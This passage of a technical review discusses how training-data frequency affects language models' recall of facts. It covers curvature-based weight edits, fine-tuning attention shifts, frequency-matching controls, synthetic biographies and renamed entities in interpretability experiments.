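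After the edit, the model recited only 3.4% of a set of training passages that it had previously reproduced almost perfectly. It kept 74% to 86% of its original accuracy on factual questions asked without a source text, and 93% to 99% on questions asked with one. The edit therefore mainly impairs answers that the model has to draw from its weights.

Across 26 factual relations, the edit hardly changed accuracy on relations at the frequent end, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on company CEOs fell by a relative 78%. Merullo and colleagues took their ordering from the earlier linear-map study, which ranked relations by how readily they form linear structure in the first OLMo model, and they note that it is not exactly a frequency ordering. The difference may also come from the kind of relation, since a question about a company's CEO has many possible answers. The relative fall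 is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy, since drops from 50% to 11% and from 5% to 1.1% are both 78%.

Still, we should expect the edit to harm recall of rare facts, because it ranks directions by their curvature averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. A direction that matters greatly for recalling one company's CEO but for nothing else will have low average curvature, so the edit is likely to remove it. The method's measure of importance therefore depends on how often a fact comes up in that text.

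The two studies do not contradict each other. LASER ranks components by their size in the matrix, while the curvature method ranks them by their average importance for predicting text. The studies also used different models and layers. Sharma and colleagues selected the reduction that most improved accuracy, whereas Merullo and colleagues selected edits that suppressed recitation. The curvature study also tested singular value truncation, but tuned it to suppress recitation, so that test does not replicate LASER. Merullo and colleagues do mention that such truncation can make a model drop function words, which fits the simpler explanation for GPT-J's gains.

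A fair test would apply both kinds of removal to the same layers of one model and plot accuracy against how often each fact appears in the training data. It should also score the correct answer against other entities of the same type, so that making "the" less likely would not count as recovering a fact.

### Relying on the relation instead of the subject

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that a model can store a fact and still give a generic answer because it attends too little to the subject. For example, when asked for an obscure person's occupation, it may answer "actor", which is plausible for anyone.

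They work this out in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each fact has a salience, the score that the subject token alone gives to the correct answer:

S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s)

where φ turns a token into a vector and W is the model's value matrix. They prove a lower bound on salience that grows with the number of times the subject and relation appear together in training, under certain assumptions about the training process.

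A simplified version with two answers shows how salience and attention interact. The subject gives the correct answer a score of S, the relation gives a generic answer a score of R, and a share p of the attention goes to the subject. The correct answer wins if

p·S > (1 − p)·R

With R = 2, a popular fact with S = 8 needs 20% of the attention on the subject, while a rare fact with S = 1 needs 67%. If attention splits evenly, the model gets the popular fact right and the rare one wrong, even though it has stored both. Here, weak storage makes retrieval fragile, so the error can't be cleanly attributed to one or the other.

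Fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer questions, causes the shift of attention towards the relation. When a training fact has low salience, the relation can predict its answer better than the subject does, so the update moves attention to the relation. This change affects every subject because all questions of that type share the same relation token. Training on well-known facts moves attention back towards the subject.

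Ghosal and colleagues tested this with PopQA questions about country, sport and occupation. They used only questions with the answers "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them into a popular and an unpopular half. Both halves therefore taught the same answers and differed only in how well known the subjects were. They then tested the fine-tuned models on questions with other answers:

| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy |
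|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.1% |
| Popular subjects | 44.5% |
| Unpopular subjects | 37.4% |

The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but a gap appeared as less popular questions were included. This is good evidence of a retrieval problem, because both models started from the same weights and neither saw the test answers during fine-tuning.

The Llama-2-7B model trained on popular subjects also put more attention on the subject's tokens, as the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism because attention weights do not show how much the answer depends on those tokens. Bajpai and colleagues found that Llama-2 attends more to key tokens in obscure questions, but they also counted words for the relation as key tokens, so their finding does not contradict the theory.

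Ghosal and colleagues did no causal tracing, but their proposal implies a prediction that tracing could test. For the same question, adding noise to the subject should lower the answer's probability less in the model fine-tuned on unpopular subjects than in the other fine-tuned model, and adding noise to the relation words should lower it more. That model's raw peak at the last subject token would then be lower, even though both models learned the fact from the same pretraining text.

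The normalized effect might not reveal a shift from the subject towards the relation. In the one-layer model, everything the subject contributes passes through a single position, so restoring that position recovers all of the lost probability whether the subject received 80% of the attention or 20%. Studies should therefore also report the total effect and corrupt the relation as well as the subject.

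Existing results fit the prediction without confirming it. In LLaMA-3-8B, Cheang and colleagues found that wrong answers about obscure subjects rarely depended strongly on the subject, but a model that knows nothing about a subject would also behave that way. The proposal also cannot explain the 2022 tracing results, since GPT-2 XL was not fine-tuned on questions. It is more relevant to instruction-tuned models such as those Park and Jo traced, where the tracing map could depend on the popularity of the facts used in fine-tuning as well as on their frequency in pretraining.

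## Frequency-matched controls: synthetic biographies and renamed entities

Many comparisons between groups of facts are weakened because one group appeared more often in the model's training data. Researchers can keep the real facts and adjust for this difference afterwards, or build the data so that exposure is equal from the start.

### Stratifying, matching and regression

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the tracing peak at the last subject token is lower for people whose names hint at the answer, and traces citizenship facts for one group with revealing names and one without. If the researcher keeps only the facts the model answers correctly, the people with revealing names will probably be more obscure, because the model can guess their citizenship from their names. A lower peak for that group could then come from the hint or from rarity.

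Stratifying means sorting the facts into frequency bands and comparing the groups within each band. Fouilhé and colleagues sorted countries this way by word frequency. This works only if frequency differences within a band don't matter. But in a band from 1,000 to 10,000 co-occurrences, one group could cluster near the bottom and the other near the top, leaving almost a tenfold difference in frequency. Narrower bands reduce the problem but contain fewer facts.

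Matching pairs each fact in one group with a fact of similar frequency in the other. Researchers who use it assume that the matching variables include everything that matters, and that they can still answer the original question after dropping unmatched facts.

Regression keeps all the facts and fits an equation such as

effect = a + b · log(frequency) + c · group

where c is the difference between the groups at equal frequency. This only works if the effect really changes with frequency along the assumed line. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, give a reason to doubt a straight one. They tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that recall follows an S-shaped curve as model size and topic frequency grow on a logarithmic scale. The two variables explained 60% of the variance across 16 models from four families.

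An invented example shows what a straight line does to such a curve:

| Co-occurrences | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

One group has equal numbers of facts at the three lowest counts, and the other has equal numbers at the three highest. Both follow the same curve, so group membership has no effect on accuracy. Average accuracy is 21% in the first group and 79% in the second. The fitted line rises 24 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, and the groups are two such increases apart, so the line accounts for 48 of the 57 points between them. The regression attributes the other 9 points to group membership, even though the groups have identical accuracy at 1,000 co-occurrences, where they overlap. A curved term would fix this, but the researcher has to know to include it.

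### Matching facts within one relation

A researcher can match facts using simple rules instead of an equation. In an invented example, a researcher has six citizenship facts about people with revealing names and six about people without them, and uses three rules to pair facts across the groups. The co-occurrence counts of person and country may differ by at most 0.2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.6. The countries' own counts may differ by at most 0.3, a factor of 2. The two people's names must have the same number of tokens.

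The logarithm makes the tolerance proportional, so 10 and 16 mentions are as close as 10,000 and 16,000. In each cell, the fact with a revealing name comes first.

| | Log co-occurrence | Log answer count | Tokens in name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1, 4.2 | 6.5, 6.4 | 3, 3 | Paired |
| 2 | 3.6, 3.5 | 6.2, 6.3 | 3, 3 | Paired |
| 3 | 3.0, 3.1 | 6.4, 5.3 | 2, 2 | Dropped |
| 4 | 2.5, 2.6 | 5.6, 5.5 | 4, 4 | Paired |
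| 5 | 1.9, 2.1 | 5.8, 6.0 | 4, 4 | Paired |
| 6 | 1.1, 4.8 | 6.0, 6.6 | 5, 2 | Dropped |

Row 3 shows why answer frequency needs its own rule. The two people are close in co-occurrence, but one country appears about 13 times as often as the other in the training text, so a model might be more likely to guess it.

Before matching, the typical co-occurrence count is 4.8 times as high for people without revealing names as for people with them. After matching, it is 1.2 times as high. Researchers usually report this gap as a standardized mean difference (the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation), which here falls from 0.65 to 0.07. The average gap in name length falls from half a token to zero, and the gap in log answer count falls from 0.07 to 0.03.

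Matching drops 4 of the 12 facts, including those for the people with the fewest co-occurrences (about 13) and the most (about 63,000). The matched result therefore applies only to the range where the groups overlap. This is a serious limitation for research on rare facts, since the rarest facts often have no match.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports the same trade-off on real data. It matched features of sparse autoencoders, instead of facts, by how often they fire:

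| Largest allowed difference in frequency rank | Pairs kept | Standardized difference left |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | 0.165 |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | 0.080 |
| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | 0.034 |

The accuracy gap was 1.6 points without matching for firing frequency and between 2.0 and 2.5 points with it, so firing frequency did not explain the gap. The paper notes that features matched for frequency may still differ in content, and the same is true of facts matched for frequency.

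### Why name length needs a rule

Popular names tend to have fewer tokens, and name length can also affect a trace directly. A left-to-right model has to use attention to combine the tokens of a five-token name at its last position, whereas a one-token name doesn't need this step. Two facts with equal co-occurrence counts could therefore have different peaks because their names differ in token count.

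The direction of the effect differs between studies. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compared matched single-token and split names in eight models. Task-related adjectives were generally more accessible in the middle layers for the single-token names. This difference was clear in seven models on a fellowship task but in only three on a lending task. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025), models did worst on Arabic place names that formed a single token, especially when the token was also an ordinary word.

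Name length also leaves much of the variation unexplained. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether Qwen's internal state for a name in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, was closest to its state for the same name in Latin letters. Among 159 names of 11 or 12 tokens, it was closest for 36 and not for the other 123. Matching names exactly on token count is safer than adding a regression term for length, because it does not assume that longer names always make recall harder.

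In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured how far name length could explain an entity-recognition result. The study gave four Polish language models famous, obscure and invented names and measured how widely activity spread across the MLP neurons. Among athletes, the neuron measures separated famous from invented names with scores of 0.95 to 0.98, where the score is the probability of ranking a random pair of names correctly and 0.5 is chance. Token count alone scored 0.68 with one tokenizer and 0.61 with the other.

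The more useful control compares famous athletes with obscure real ones and leaves out the invented names. In the two larger models, token count barely separated these two groups (0.52), while the neuron measures scored at least 0.97, so name length cannot explain their scores. But the neuron measures also separated obscure real athletes from invented ones, with scores between 0.70 and 0.82, so something about the invented names other than length probably affected the results. Token counts could not be matched exactly for cities, because some large Polish cities have single-token names and any plausible invented name takes several tokens.

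### Invented people with known exposure

Researchers can match entities only on what they have counted, and even the best tools for counting mentions in training text miss or confuse names. They don't need to search for mentions of invented people, because they write all the text about them. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), synthetic biographies also let researchers ensure that no fact follows from another, so a correct answer requires recall.

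Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, used this method to study models that have learned two contradictory facts about one person. They invented 2,000 people and removed any name that occurs in OpenWebText, which they used as GPT-2's training text. Birthplaces, universities and companies have random names such as "University of Ukopnwm", each with a different first token. Each person has one biography, and 1,000 of them have a second that gives a different university or company.

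The researchers further trained two copies of each pretrained model. They trained the mixed copy on all 3,000 biographies and the clean copy on only the 2,000 without contradictions. For GPT-2 XL, they made 40 passes through the data, so each biography in a copy's training set appeared exactly 40 times.

They first used the logit lens to estimate how much each part of a layer adds to an answer's probability:

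attention contribution = P(after attention) − P(before attention)

MLP contribution = P(after MLP) − P(after attention)

In GPT-2 XL, late attention layers made the largest contributions. To test these layers, Pham and colleagues ran the same prompt through both copies of the model, patched one attention layer's output at the last token from the clean copy into the mixed one, and checked whether the answer changed from the second biography's fact to the first's. Patching between two copies rather than two prompts has the advantage of keeping the person and the wording the same.

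They repeated the experiment with contradictions about real subjects from a dataset called DynamicQA. The table shows how often patching the best layer changed the answer:

| | Layers in model | Invented people | Real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 21.4% (layer 44) | 14.1% (layer 46) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 61.9% (layer 14) | 42.5% (layer 14) |
| OPT-2.7B | 32 | 66.5% (layer 28) | 30.3% (layer 28) |
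| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 58.6% (layer 35) | 27.4% (layer 33) |

The best layer was always near the end of the network. The patching covered only attention at the last token, so this result does not rule out a recall site in the MLPs at the subject.

### Two training sets with different frequencies

The clean and mixed copies read different numbers of biographies, so patching might transfer an effect of exposure instead of an effect of the contradiction. A university that happened to occur in many of the second biographies would be more familiar to the mixed copy. Pham and colleagues checked this by comparing the entity frequencies of the two training sets, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

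JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the two frequency distributions, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance between distributions used earlier for the logit lens. The result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. The measured value was about 0.00099. If every entity's share of mentions differed by the same proportion, that difference would be roughly 7% to 9%, such as 4.0% of mentions in one set and 4.3% in the other.

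However, the divergence compares only shares, and differences in total mentions are also a concern. A university mentioned 80 times in 2,000 biographies and 120 times in 3,000 has the same share in both sets, but the mixed copy was trained on 50% more mentions of it.

In a second check, Pham and colleagues shuffled the facts in the contradictory biographies and gave them to new people. The resulting training set had the same entity frequencies as the mixed one but no contradictions. They trained new clean copies of GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B on it and repeated the patching. The results were largely identical, so exposure to the universities and companies probably does not explain where patching worked in these two models.

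The rerun apparently doesn't equalize exposure to the people. Someone with a contradictory biography still appears in two biographies in the mixed set but only one in the clean set. Giving those people a second biography in the clean set, with the same facts in different words, would correct this.

The study controlled frequency as a nuisance variable and did not test its effect. To test it, a researcher could randomly assign each invented person 1, 10 or 100 biographies and then trace facts about them. Random assignment would make name length, answer frequency and the share of names that hint at the answer similar across the groups on average, without any matching. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes an experimental approach for real facts that finds related pretraining documents by subject-object co-occurrence, changes the data and repeats each training run five times. It examines when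 models learn facts, not where they recall them. Only a fraction of the documents that mention both subject and object contain enough information to answer the question, so changing the number of co-occurrences does not change the amount of evidence equally.

### What invented biographies leave out

Showing a model an invented biography forty times is a poor substitute for forty real mentions of a person. Pham and colleagues used five biography templates and repeated the same biographies on each pass through the data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses five sentence templates for each attribute. A real person appears in interviews, lists and news reports that connect them to other people and places, which could give a model several ways to recall the same fact.

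*How do language models learn facts?* treats varied wording as crucial for learning a fact instead of memorizing a text. One of Pham and colleagues' prompts repeats the opening of a biography up to "University of", so a model could complete it by reciting memorized text. When they tried differently worded prompts in GPT-2 XL, layers 43 and 44 still had the largest effects, so recitation is less likely to explain why the effects peak there.

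The lower success rates on real subjects suggest that interventions separate two facts less cleanly than synthetic results indicate. When the subject was real, fewer of the 30 attention heads that contributed most to each answer favoured only one of the two answers. Pham and colleagues attribute this to uncontrolled mentions of the answers in pretraining. Part of the gap in success rates may come from scoring, since they checked only the first token for invented people but the whole answer for real subjects.

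### One entity under a common and a rare name

Renaming entities provides some of the control of synthetic data while still testing real facts. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B-IT the same questions about 500 entities under both a common name and a rare alias, such as "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name.

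Che and Li used these pairs to test a sparse-autoencoder feature that Ferrando and colleagues had linked to recognizing known entities. Common names activate the feature more strongly, so it might make the fact accessible. They ran the question with the rare alias and set the feature, at the name's last token, to its value for the common name. For comparison, they copied over the entire hidden state at that position.

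| Change to the question with the rare alias | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Use the common name | +11.2 points | 7.6 to 14.8 |
| Install the feature's common-name value | −0.2 points | −2.0 to 1.6 |
| Copy the whole hidden state | +10.6 points | 7.2 to 14.0 |

The feature increases with the common name but does not produce the name's benefit. A faulty intervention is unlikely to explain this, because the installed values were very close to the intended ones. Copying the state showed that the missing information was present at that position, but not which part of the state holds it.

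Che and Li also show why the size of an intervention matters. They adjusted a related feature that responds to unknown entities. Setting it near the 95th percentile of its natural values raised the rate at which the model declined to answer by only 1.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Setting it to almost four times its highest natural value raised the rate by 12 points. A similar check would be useful for the entity-neuron experiments.

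The alias test separates storing a fact from retrieving it through a particular name. When a model answers correctly about Battlefield Play4Free but not about BFP4F, the simplest explanation is that the model has stored the fact but the alias fails to retrieve it. Comparing a famous game with an obscure one cannot show this, because the model may never have learned the obscure game's genre. The two games may also have different answers, which would vary in frequency and length. With an alias, the entity, relation and answer stay the same. So do the page views, which means an analysis based on them would treat the two questions as equally easy.

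The later layers produced the answer once the common name's state was copied in, so the failure with the alias mostly arises at or before that point.

### How aliases differ apart from frequency

A model could guess from the word "Battlefield" that a game is about war, without having stored its genre, but the alias "BFP4F" gives little hint. Copying the hidden state from the full name to the alias would also copy this clue, so the accuracy gain for such a pair reflects both the alias's rarity and its lack of a hint.

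Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, show that the type of alias affects whether models answer correctly. They used Wikipedia's redirects, which link alternative titles to the main article, to build 15,888 pairs of questions about the same fact. Across 13 models, correctness changed least with spelling variants and most with alternative names and abbreviations. Initialisms were especially difficult, while long versions of a name worked better, possibly because they preserve clues. An alias sometimes works better than the standard title. Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked for José García Castro's sport but correctly answered "soccer" when the question used his alias, Pepillo II.

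They also separated an entity's frequency under all its names from the frequency of the particular name used. Partial correlation, a form of regression adjustment, removes the linear effect of one variable before measuring how the others are related. In Pythia-12B, accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.14 with entity frequency and 0.07 with name frequency. For redirect names alone, the figures were 0.15 and 0.06. A famous person's fame therefore still seems to improve accuracy when the person is referred to by a rare alias, so such an alias cannot substitute for the name of an obscure person.

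These correlations are small and come from a selected sample. Nishida and colleagues kept only names that an entity-linking program had found at least once in the training text, which left 4,284 of 30,560 questions for Pythia. This filter removed many of the rarest names. The program may also miss unusual aliases more often than standard names, which would tend to make name frequency look less important than it is.

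Invented people could solve the alias problem too. Each person would have two unrelated names of equal token length, chosen at random so that neither is a clue to the answer. One name would appear in 100 training passages and the other in 5, with a few passages stating that both belong to the same person. Researchers could test the effect of name frequency by tracing the same fact through each name, and the effect of entity frequency by varying the total number of passages per person.
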